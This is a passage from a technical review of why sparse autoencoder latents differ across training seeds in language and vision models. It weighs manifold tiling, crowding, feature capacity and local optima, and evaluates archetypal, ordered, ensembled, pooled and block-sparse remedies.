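If n of the singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. To make the comparison fair, Gerasimov and colleagues used the same number of latents from each group:

| Share of other SAEs with a counterpart | Effective rank / 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
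| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

Unstable latents span 20% to 27% fewer dimensions than stable ones. But they still span 450 to 500 dimensions, which is most of GPT-2's activation space and far more than the one or two dimensions of a curve or surface.

The researchers then took the main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE and measured how much of the unstable latents in another SAE they explained. These directions explained almost as much as the second SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that changing the seed mostly changes the basis within a shared subspace.

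However, subspaces this large overlap whatever the SAEs learn. Any two 451-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 134 dimensions, and a randomly chosen one captures on average 59% of a random direction's squared length. Real activations also vary much more along some axes than others, which would draw every SAE's decoder directions towards the same axes. A useful baseline would measure how well the stable latents of one SAE, or a random sample of all its latents, explain the unstable latents of another. Gerasimov and colleagues report a random baseline for artificial data but none for GPT-2.

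In a more convincing test, they trained a simple linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, then applied it to an SAE from a different seed. It did almost as well there as on the original SAE, with F1 scores of roughly 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. F1 combines the share of unstable latents that the classifier finds with the share of the latents it labels unstable that actually are. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score only 0.18.

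Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in a recognisable region of the space. They may tile manifolds there, but many respond to word fragments such as "Tor" or "cran", so the region could just be where GPT-2 represents spelling.

A high effective rank doesn't rule out manifolds either, because a hundred manifolds that each span five dimensions could together span 500. To test for manifolds, one would have to sort the unstable latents into families and check whether each family spans the same few dimensions in every SAE.

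### Twenty directions in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which the mechanism must operate. Each 32-dimensional vector was the sum of eight directions, all at the same strength, from a known set of 100. Eighty of the 100 directions were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 spread-out directions nearly every time, but latents for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

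Each vector contains 1.6 directions from the plane on average. When two of them occur together, their sum is another vector in the same plane, so the SAE has little information about which two were added. The latents for the plane did span fewer dimensions than the other latents, and their subspaces matched across seeds better than random subspaces would.

The plane in this experiment contains 20 separate directions rather than a continuum, so it resembles a manifold less than it appears to. There is one correct set of directions, which the SAEs fail to find. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered part of it. They took vectors for which only one unstable latent was active, subtracted the other latents' contributions, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were. An evenly covered circle would have no such clusters.

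Whether tiling can explain such a low reappearance rate depends on how many latents lie in the plane. A single latent per SAE, pointing in a random direction, would give about the same rate. But if four or more latents were spread evenly around the plane, each would have a counterpart wherever the cut points fell. So either the SAEs had very few latents in the plane, or many of the latents pointed partly out of it and mixed in other directions.

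When the researchers put the recovered directions into the SAE, froze them and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve. The true directions and the wrong ones apparently scored equally well on the objective, much as two tilings of a circle would. Gerasimov and colleagues present all this as evidence for one mechanism that can produce instability, but say it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

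### Crowded latents return more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary are more repeatable across seeds than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, which would make sense if manifolds leave SAEs free to choose their latents, because a crowded region could be divided in many ways, while every seed would have to find an isolated direction.

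They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens for each sparsity level. They called a latent stable if it had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had no such counterpart in either. They left out latents with a counterpart in only one of them. At k = 64, about 64% of all latents were stable.

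Lim and colleagues computed six statistics for each latent, aiming to predict its stability without training other SAEs. Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and the ten nearest decoder directions in the same SAE. Reconstruction contribution is the increase in squared error when the latent is switched off on tokens where it is active.

They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

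| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from all six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of encoder weights | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

All six predictors together reached an AUROC of 0.869. Crowding was the best single predictor, and more crowded latents were more likely to return. In a separate run with five seeds and half as many tokens, crowding alone reached 0.857. It was also the best single predictor on GPT-2, though with a lower AUROC of 0.698.

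The combined predictor transferred well between models of the same family. When trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.831 for a predictor trained on Pythia-410M itself. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for one trained on GPT-2, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. It predicted less well at k = 256, where 69% of latents were dead and only 3.4% were stable.

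### Do the matches divide the inputs in the same way?

The link between crowding and stability is not in itself evidence against arbitrary cuts. A finely tiled manifold is crowded, and its latents pass the 0.7 rule even if the two SAEs cut it in different places. Lim and colleagues raise this possibility as a consequence of the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues describe.

They tested it in two ways. First, they randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, which keeps its crowded and empty regions but breaks any link with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latents matched at the 0.7 threshold. When they lowered the threshold until the usual share of latents counted as stable, crowding predicted which latents were stable no better than chance (0.501). Crowding alone therefore doesn't create matches. But the rotation would also misalign two different tilings of the same manifold,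 so this test can't rule out such tilings.

In the other test, Lim and colleagues correlated each stable latent's activations with those of its best match in another SAE. The median correlation was 0.90, but it was at most 0.03 for both the second-best match and the latent's nearest neighbour in its own SAE.

Randomly placed cut points would give a different pattern. Suppose that two SAEs divide a long curve into narrow tiles of equal width, and that one set of tiles is shifted against the other by a random amount. A tile then shares part of its range with its best match and part with its second-best match. The expected medians depend on whether activations are constant across a tile or rise and fall gradually, here like half a sine wave, and on whether neighbouring tiles overlap:

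| | Best match | Second-best match | Neighbour in same SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant activation, no overlap | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gradual activation, no overlap | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gradual activation, half overlapping | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Measured by Lim and colleagues | 0.90 | At most 0.03 | At most 0.03 |

None of the three versions fits the measured latents. Tiles without overlap correlate too weakly with their best match. Overlapping tiles can reach a correlation of 0.90 with their best match, but they also correlate with their second-best match and their neighbours, and the measured latents don't.

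Fine tiling should be most common among the most crowded latents. Their best matches had a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the most isolated latents. If the cuts were random, the correlation would not rise with crowding, because it depends on the shift as a fraction of a tile's width, not on the width itself.

So most stable latents in these SAEs are not arbitrary tiles that match only in cosine similarity. A minority could be, because the median gives little information about the other half of the latents. All the SAEs were also trained on the same data in the same order, which may have made their cut points more similar. The test covers only stable latents, because an unstable latent has no close counterpart to correlate it with. It therefore doesn't show whether arbitrary cuts explain the unstable ones.

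### Why crowded latents might be stable

Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every SAE has to represent, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) points to a more specific reason. It derives conditions that the best solutions of an L1-penalised objective must meet. These conditions rule out a dictionary in which one latent is active only when another is. For example, an optimal dictionary can't have both a latent for labradors and a latent for dogs, because every labrador is a dog.

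Feature splitting removes this conflict by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, and absorption removes it by keeping "dog" only for breeds without their own latent. Both leave latents that are never active together. Their directions are probably similar, because each includes whatever the network represents about dogs in general. This produces a crowded region where close neighbours don't fire on the same tokens, as Lim and colleagues observed. The boundaries between breeds are real, so different seeds would find the same boundaries.

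Crowded latents could then represent separate categories with a common parent, such as punctuation marks or days of the week, more often than a continuum. Lim and colleagues did not check which concepts these latents represent, so this is a conjecture.

### Tiles that point in different directions

A defender of the manifold explanation could reply that crowding is a poor test for tiles. Bhalla and colleagues note that latents on adjacent patches of a manifold need not have similar decoder directions, because the manifold may bend sharply between them. Latents that capture a manifold as a basis may even have perpendicular decoder directions. An isolated latent that does not reappear could therefore still belong to a manifold.

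They have some evidence for this. They took the three latents that best represented each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to sort the nine latents back into their groups. Measures of joint activity, including the Ising couplings, separated the groups most clearly, but the cosine between decoder directions did not. Nine latents is a very small sample, but in principle latents that represent the same concept can have very different decoder directions. For example, when three latents tile a circle, neighbouring directions are 120 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.5.

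Coarse tilings like this one are also the kind in which arbitrary cuts can produce orphans, and fine tilings seem to be uncommon. Michaud and colleagues looked for latents with nearly identical neighbours in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In some of these SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. Latents that divided a flat circle into 26 or more tiles would have neighbours that close.

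In the SAE they examined more closely, each of these latents had a dead latent as its nearest neighbour. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there, until one latent in each pair came too close to another and the sparsity penalty killed it. SAEs for the image model Inception-v1 had more near-identical neighbours, but these may simply be duplicates.

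After this reply, the explanation relies on coarsely covered manifolds and on manifolds that bend through many dimensions. It is also harder to test, because neither crowding nor decoder cosines can show which latents belong to a manifold. Joint activity could show this, so one test would be to fit the Ising couplings separately in several SAEs and check whether unstable latents belong to manifold-like groups more often than stable ones do, and whether those groups span the same subspaces across SAEs. Nobody seems to have done this with SAEs that differ only in seed.

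### Rare features competing for latents

Some unstable latents may represent features so rare or weak that only some SAEs learn them. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, a network has a fixed set of atomic features, and an SAE with too few latents learns the most common ones. SAEs trained with different seeds should then agree on common features and differ on those that are barely common enough, or slightly too rare, to get a latent.

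Many features would be almost tied at that point. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly activation frequency falls with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs. At the slopes they found, the latent ranked 10,000th activates only about 6% to 8% less often than the one ranked 9,000th. If features have a similar distribution, small differences between runs could easily determine which ones receive a latent.

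Frequency is a weak predictor, however. Its AUROC was 0.610 on Pythia-70M and about 0.49 on GPT-2, which is no better than guessing. Song and colleagues found much lower agreement for rare latents, but the two results are compatible because rarity matters for extremely rare latents and explains little about the rest. Song and colleagues' least consistent latents were active on fewer than three of every million tokens, while Lim and colleagues excluded any latent active on fewer than about 76 per million.

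An unstable latent can also be fairly common even when the features it represents are rare, for example if it covers several unrelated word fragments. And how much a latent reduces the reconstruction loss depends on its strength as well as its frequency. Reconstruction contribution predicted stability nearly as well as crowding did. This fits a version of the capacity explanation in which seeds agree on the latents that reduce the loss most and differ on those that reduce it least.

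The manifold explanation could fit this too, since moving a cut point also changes the loss very little. Enlarging the dictionary would be a clearer test, because it should ease competition for latents and make unstable latents rarer. Unstable latents did become rarer at layer 4 of GPT-2, but not consistently at most of the other layers that Gerasimov and colleagues tried.

Latents that combine simpler features could vary between SAEs for a related reason. One SAE might have a latent for blue squares, while another has one for red circles. The meta-SAE experiments have not yet separated stable latents from unstable ones, so they can't show whether combinations are more common among the unstable ones.

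### Ties or local optima?

Cuts are arbitrary when several dictionaries have the same loss. Training could also stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the dictionary lowers the loss but a very different dictionary would. Different seeds would then end at different optima, some with higher loss than others.

Dorrell shows that the search for the best dictionary becomes convex once the number of latents reaches N(N + 1)/2 for N activation vectors, so that every local optimum is also a global one. For a million vectors, that is about 500 billion latents. An optimal dictionary of that size can have a separate latent for every direction in which the data lie. It would have no cut points on which dictionaries could differ, but it also wouldn't group inputs into concepts. With a realistic number of latents, there is no guarantee that training finds the best dictionary.

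Unfinished training seems a less likely cause. Dorrell checked an L1-penalised SAE on GPT-2 against a necessary condition for a local optimum and found no violations in 14 million pairs of latents. The condition is not sufficient, so the SAE may still not have been at an optimum. Even if it was, the check can't show whether a better dictionary exists.

The image-model SAEs that Li trained suggest that bad local optima are not common, since those might make some seeds do visibly worse than others. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the five seeds left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained and had 552 to 554 latents active at once. But only 12% of matched latents had the same effect when Li removed them.

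Ties would produce nearly equal losses, but so could imperfect training. An SAE has thousands of latents, and each run could get different ones wrong. These mistakes would average out, so every seed could end with about the same loss even if none reached the lowest possible loss.

Results from better encoders suggest that local optima, rather than ties, explain the instability of at least some latents. The SAEs of Nelson and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues, which refine or search for the activations on each input, were more consistent across seeds than ordinary SAEs. A better search should not make the cut points of an even circle more consistent, since all positions are equally good. But some of the penalties added to these SAEs might do so, so not all of the gains are evidence against ties.

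One could distinguish the two explanations by gradually moving the latents of one SAE towards those of another and measuring the loss. The loss should stay almost flat if the two SAEs divide the same manifold in different places, but rise along the way if they are separate local optima.

### The missing comparison of cut points

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how SAEs that differ only in their seed divide a known manifold. No one seems to have published this comparison. Bhalla and colleagues study known manifolds but vary things other than the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues compare SAEs across seeds, without locating the latents on any particular manifold.

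The most closely related results give little evidence that the cuts are arbitrary. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the latents that track line length divided it in similar ways in dictionaries of different sizes. Single-day latents in GPT-2 also agreed across sizes, and last-digit latents for years recur in SAEs of different architectures. But all of these cases have natural boundaries or a fixed starting point, so one would expect agreement here even if cuts elsewhere were arbitrary.

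A proper test could mostly use existing resources. Bhalla and colleagues used about 900 prompts that ask a model to name the colour of a hex code, a six-character screen colour code. One could order these prompts by hue, train ten or twenty SAEs from different seeds, and record the hues at which one latent stops firing and the next starts. Hue is a better choice than temperature or age because it has no ends. The model's colour words could still create boundaries, and cut points that clustered between "green" and "blue" in every SAE would show this effect.

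## Can dictionaries be made repeatable, and is that worth wanting?

Fixing the seed, the data and the order of the data makes a dictionary repeatable, but the agreement between runs is then no evidence about the network. If some activations are spread evenly around a circle, every run will divide the circle at the same places, but those places will still be arbitrary. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs that start with different latents become more similar during training. Only stabilisation suggests that the data determine the latents.

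### Tying directions to data points

An ordinary SAE can place its decoder directions anywhere, including far from any real activation vector. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each decoder vector out of the data instead. They sort the activation vectors into clusters, 32,000 in their main experiments, and keep the centre cⱼ of each. Decoder vector i is a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction uᵢ:

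dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ + uᵢ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 and ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ δ

The centres stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights and the corrections. On the image model DINOv2, matched latents from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK and 0.71 for ReLU with L1. Explained variance was 89.3%, almost the same as TopK's 89.5%.

Much of this agreement exists before training begins. In the pseudocode that Fel and colleagues published, decoder vector i starts exactly at centre i. Runs that share the centres therefore start with identical decoders, and differ only in their encoders and the order of their data. Brzozowski and Chung tested how much the shared start matters by giving it to an ordinary TopK SAE. They report the average distance between matched latents, which is 1 minus the cosine:

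| | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia 160M: distance | Pythia 160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start accounts for the whole gain, and the archetypal constraint reverses part of it. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from random starts on Pythia. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest latent in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while for TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed stabilisation. This was a short training run, and the DINOv2 test used only pictures of rabbits, so the ranking could change in other settings.

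The metric can also exaggerate agreement. Cosine measures angles from the origin, so unrelated vectors look similar if the activation vectors all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. The average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2, and both figures dropped to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation step in the public code.

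Subtracting the mean makes the average of the centres, weighted by cluster size, equal to zero, so the centres surround the origin. For every direction in which the centres vary, some weighted average of them points that way. The constraint can therefore limit a decoder vector's length but not its direction. If the data are spread evenly around a circle, the constraint permits every rotation of the dictionary, and runs produce the same rotation only because they share the same centres. A different clustering would divide the circle at different points.

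Archetypal SAEs may still be worth using for other reasons. Fel and colleagues compared latents with the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. For the largest dictionary on ConvNeXt, the average best cosine was 0.56 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK. The classifier's directions are known, so this test doesn't depend on agreement between runs. Starting from cluster centres might also explain some of this gain, since images of one class tend to cluster. On text, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct competitively.

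### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give every latent a fixed rank. Their loss averages the reconstruction error over prefixes of the dictionary:

L(x) = Σ p(ℓ) ‖x − x̂(ℓ)‖²

Here x̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction from only the first ℓ latents, and p(ℓ) is the weight of that prefix. Latent 1 contributes to every term, so the loss is lowest when the most useful direction comes first. Matryoshka SAEs work the same way but use only a few prefix lengths, while an ordered SAE uses every length.

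Wang and colleagues prove that the best dictionary under the ordered SAE loss is the true one, with its directions sorted by frequency, if the spark condition holds, activations are never negative and no two directions are equally common. On artificial data with 100 directions in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs trained from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 with each other, compared with 0.57 for TopK SAEs. They also recovered the true directions much better, at 0.81 against 0.48.

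Fixing the order of latents helps little by itself, because matching already ignores order. The method has to make the directions themselves more repeatable, and on real activations it did so only for part of the dictionary. In SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, average agreement was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs. The highest-ranked latents agreed better than those of Matryoshka SAEs with randomly drawn prefixes, but this advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70M it disappeared at about 128. Covering every prefix also takes more computing, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

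When Wang and colleagues trained two ordered SAEs on different text but from the same starting weights, average agreement rose to 0.8, one of the highest scores, and the order of the latents was almost identical. They suspect that the lower-ranked latents had hardly moved from their starting weights. They also warn that imposing the wrong order can suppress equally valid bases, so that runs agree only because one basis has a lower loss. On an even circle, rotating all the directions leaves the error of every prefix unchanged, so the loss does not determine which rotation a run learns.

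### Other changes to a single run

On artificial data, the three changes that Nelson and colleagues made to TopK gave almost the same dictionary from every seed. On Pythia 160M, the results were quite different. The overlap in this table is the share of latents active in either SAE on an input that are active in both, after matching:

| SAE | Average cosine | Overlap in active latents | Reconstruction error |
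|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 40% | 0.166 |
| With negative activations | 0.87 | 63% | 0.177 |
| Also with the overlap penalty | 0.86 | 53% | 0.179 |
| Also with five-step encoding | 0.80 | 38% | 0.148 |

Allowing negative activations helped most, probably because one latent can then replace two that point in opposite directions. The five-step encoder, which was decisive on artificial data, gave the best reconstruction but the least agreement. This weakens the argument that better encoders fix the instability, although Choi and colleagues did see gains on real networks. Nelson and colleagues attribute the problem to optimisation, saying that the encoder can represent better solutions than training finds.

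Gerasimov and colleagues tried giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, since unstable latents may lie there. The share of unstable latents fell, but explained variance got substantially worse. Longer training is a simpler way to raise agreement. Liu also found that resetting dead latents during training can seem to help if training stops too early. The resets raised the average nearest-neighbour cosine to 0.89 after ten passes through the data, but it later fell below that of SAEs without resets.

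In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung propose a change they consider more promising, which is to fix the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction at 1. They report better agreement between seeds, better reconstruction and fewer dead latents, with no extra setting to tune.

Mutual feature regularisation trains several SAEs together and pushes their latents to match. Song and colleagues object that this treats the effect rather than the cause. The method would make those SAEs divide a circle at the same points, but a separate group could divide it at different points.

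### Combining several runs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, accept that each run finds different latents and combine several runs. In naive bagging, they average the reconstructions of eight SAEs trained from different seeds, which is the same as joining the eight dictionaries and dividing every activation by eight. In boosting, they train the SAEs one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and add up the reconstructions.

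They compared these ensembles with a single expanded SAE that had as many latents. Stability here is a latent's highest cosine with any latent in four other runs, averaged over the dictionary:

| Network | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (a one-layer language model) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

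The expanded SAE is a weak baseline. It scores 0.20 on Pythia, not far above the roughly 0.15 that random directions would give, so many of its latents may have been dead or barely trained.

Bagging also scores well partly because it offers more chances of a match. If a latent has a 10% chance of appearing in any one SAE, the chance that it appears in at least one of the 32 SAEs in four other bagged ensembles is 1 − 0.9³² = 97%. Two ensembles do have more in common than two single SAEs, which helps someone who wants a list with few gaps. But each latent in the list depends on its seed as much as before. If eight SAEs each divide a circle into three tiles at random angles, a direction in one ensemble will on average be within 7 degrees of the nearest direction in another, even though the cut points are as arbitrary as they were in a single SAE.

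An ensemble requires eight training runs and contains many near-copies of the same latents. Gadgil and colleagues tested the copies' effect by removing information about gender from a classifier that predicts professions. They switched off the 20 latents most associated with gender and scored the result from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (as good as a classifier trained on balanced data). All the scores were low, but bagging scored lowest for all four pairs of professions. For professors and nurses it scored 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the expanded SAE and 0.07 for boosting. They suspect that more than 20 bagged latents represented gender, so switching off 20 left the rest active.

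Gerasimov and colleagues remove duplicates by going through the latents of several GPT-2 SAEs in turn and keeping a latent only if its cosine similarity with every latent already kept is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each kept latent recurs across the source SAEs, select the 16,384 most recurrent, and train the resulting dictionary for about 2 million more tokens. This extra training is short, so nearly all the compute goes into training the source SAEs. Just four source SAEs were enough for most of the selected latents to be highly recurrent.

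The pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents. JumpReLU also reduced instability with little or no loss of explained variance, but ReLU with L1 and the reweighted loss both reconstructed worse. On standard benchmarks, descriptions of the latents became more accurate (0.85 compared with 0.82), but the scores for removing unwanted information fell slightly. The short final training made some latents less recurrent again, which suggests that directions specific to one run help with reconstruction, even if each helps only a little.

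Of these methods, pooling has the strongest case for finding something that is in the network, because its source SAEs start from different weights and nothing forces their latents to match. But pooling selects directions that recur, and directions can recur even when the boundaries between latents don't. Suppose every source SAE divides a flat circle into 24 tiles, with the boundaries at different angles in each SAE. All the latents would count as perfectly recurrent. The 0.7 rule would keep at most seven of them, and which ones it kept would depend on the order in which the SAEs entered the pool. A direct check would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of SAEs and compare their directions and activations.

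### Learning subspaces instead of directions

If a network represents a concept on a curved surface, one can avoid choosing directions altogether. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, divide the dictionary into blocks of several directions each. For block b, the encoder computes a list of activations z_b, which can be negative. In the simplest version, only the k blocks with the longest lists stay active, and the reconstruction adds up their contributions:

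x̂ = Σ z_b D_b, over the k blocks with the largest ‖z_b‖

The rows of D_b are the block's directions. If you rotate these directions within their subspace and rotate the activations to match, both ‖z_b‖ and the reconstruction stay the same. The choice of basis that made SAE latents arbitrary therefore no longer affects which inputs activate the block. A single block with two directions can represent a whole circle, so there are no cut points to compare.

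On artificial data made by summing known manifolds, blocks recovered the shapes much better than an SAE, even when the researchers picked the SAE's best directions for each manifold. In the image model InceptionV1, single neurons and SAE latents respond to curves at particular angles, while one block represented the full range of angles. The method also estimates how common such concepts are. With 16 directions available per block on DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, most concepts effectively used between two and four.

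Researchers still have to choose the block size. A manifold will spread over several blocks if they are too small, and the cuts may return. If blocks are too large, two concepts that often occur together could share one, because sharing frees one of the k places for something else. This would repeat the blue-square problem with subspaces. A block can also hide real boundaries. If the days of the week are seven separate states, one block for the week is less informative than seven latents, unless the researcher looks inside it.

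Fel, Kowal and Byun doubt that block sparsity suits every kind of network, and they report no comparison between seeds. Such a comparison would be easy to score with the overlap ‖UVᵀ‖² / g, where U and V are orthonormal bases for two blocks of g directions each. The overlap is 1 if the blocks span the same subspace, whatever the bases. It averages only 0.005 for random blocks of four directions in 768 dimensions, so chance overlap is much less of a problem than it was for the large subspaces of GPT-2's unstable latents.

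### Grouping latents after training

Bhalla and colleagues keep the ordinary SAE and look for groups of latents that belong to the same manifold. Simple correlation is a poor guide, because two latents can be active together only because both accompany a third. The Ising model separates direct links from indirect ones. It sets sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active on an input and −1 if it is not, and gives every pattern of activity a probability:

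p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures its direct link with latent j. With all other latents held fixed, switching latent j on multiplies the odds that latent i is active by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.25 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by 7.4.

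Latents that form a basis have positive couplings and latents that act as separate tiles have negative ones, so Bhalla and colleagues group latents with strong couplings of either sign. In a BatchTopK SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

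Grouping latents makes it possible to ignore differences in how SAEs divide a concept, though the divisions still depend on the seed. Two SAEs could divide colour differently and still each have a group for colour. However, the quality of the groups depends on the latents. A latent that responds both to colours and to something unrelated will link two groups that should be separate. The method also requires estimating more than 500 million couplings for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround until better tools exist.

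### Should consistency be a standard test?

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between seeds as routinely as they report reconstruction error. Interpreting a dictionary takes a lot of work, and if latents recur, the labels from one SAE can be reused for the next. Steering, unlearning and bias removal also rely on the assumption that the edited latent is well defined. Song and colleagues' case is strongest for SAEs trained on private data, because outsiders who receive only the dictionary and its descriptions can't check a latent against the data. Recurrence in independent runs is some of the best evidence these outsiders can get that a latent isn't an accident of one run.

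A shared public dictionary would let everyone reuse labels even if dictionaries trained from different seeds disagreed. But a result that was an accident of that dictionary would look reproducible, because everyone would be testing it on the same dictionary.

A more serious problem is that PW-MCC, the score Song and colleagues propose, compares only decoder directions. Whether a label or an edit carries over to another dictionary depends on when the latents are active. The TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had an average decoder cosine similarity of 0.81, about the level that Song and colleagues describe as high, yet they shared only 40% of their active latents. A standard test should therefore also compare activations and, where edits matter, the effects of removing latents. It should also require different starting weights for each run, because otherwise methods will score higher merely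 for using the same ones.

Leask and colleagues, by contrast, see no sign of one correct dictionary and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. According to Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's latents as a useful decomposition rather than a universal list. The best argument for this view is that usefulness can be measured directly, and the dictionaries that agree most aren't always the most useful. Of the three methods that Gadgil and colleagues compared, bagging was the most stable but the worst at removing gender. Among Nelson and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia, the one with the most agreement was worse than plain TopK at removing unwanted correlations.

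Repeatability matters less when a dictionary can be scored on a task. If someone steers a model with a latent and the output changes as intended, it hardly matters whether another seed would have produced the same latent. But researchers also use SAEs to find things they did not know to look for, and then they have no score for deciding which dictionary to trust. A missing latent is especially hard to interpret, because another seed might have produced it.

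Nelson and colleagues call repeatability a "bare minimum" for explaining mechanisms, since two SAEs that give different mechanisms cannot both be right. That is too strong for some cases. A latent for Monday and Tuesday in one SAE and a latent for Tuesday and Wednesday in another can both accurately describe where activation vectors lie. They conflict only if researchers also claim that each latent matches how the network itself divides the days.

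Bhalla and colleagues would give up that claim and expect the manifold to recur instead. This is hard to argue with for a true continuum, because any method that makes latents agree there must do it by convention. A convention can help people share labels, but it shouldn't count as a discovery about the network.

The manifold view is less useful where the network has separate states, since a single latent may then be the right unit. It also doesn't yet cover the many unstable latents that respond to word fragments, since nobody has shown that "Tor" and "cran" lie on a common curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. Their proposal has to pass the same test as the others. Blocks or groups of latents are the better unit only if they recur across seeds more reliably than single latents do, by a measure that allows for chance.
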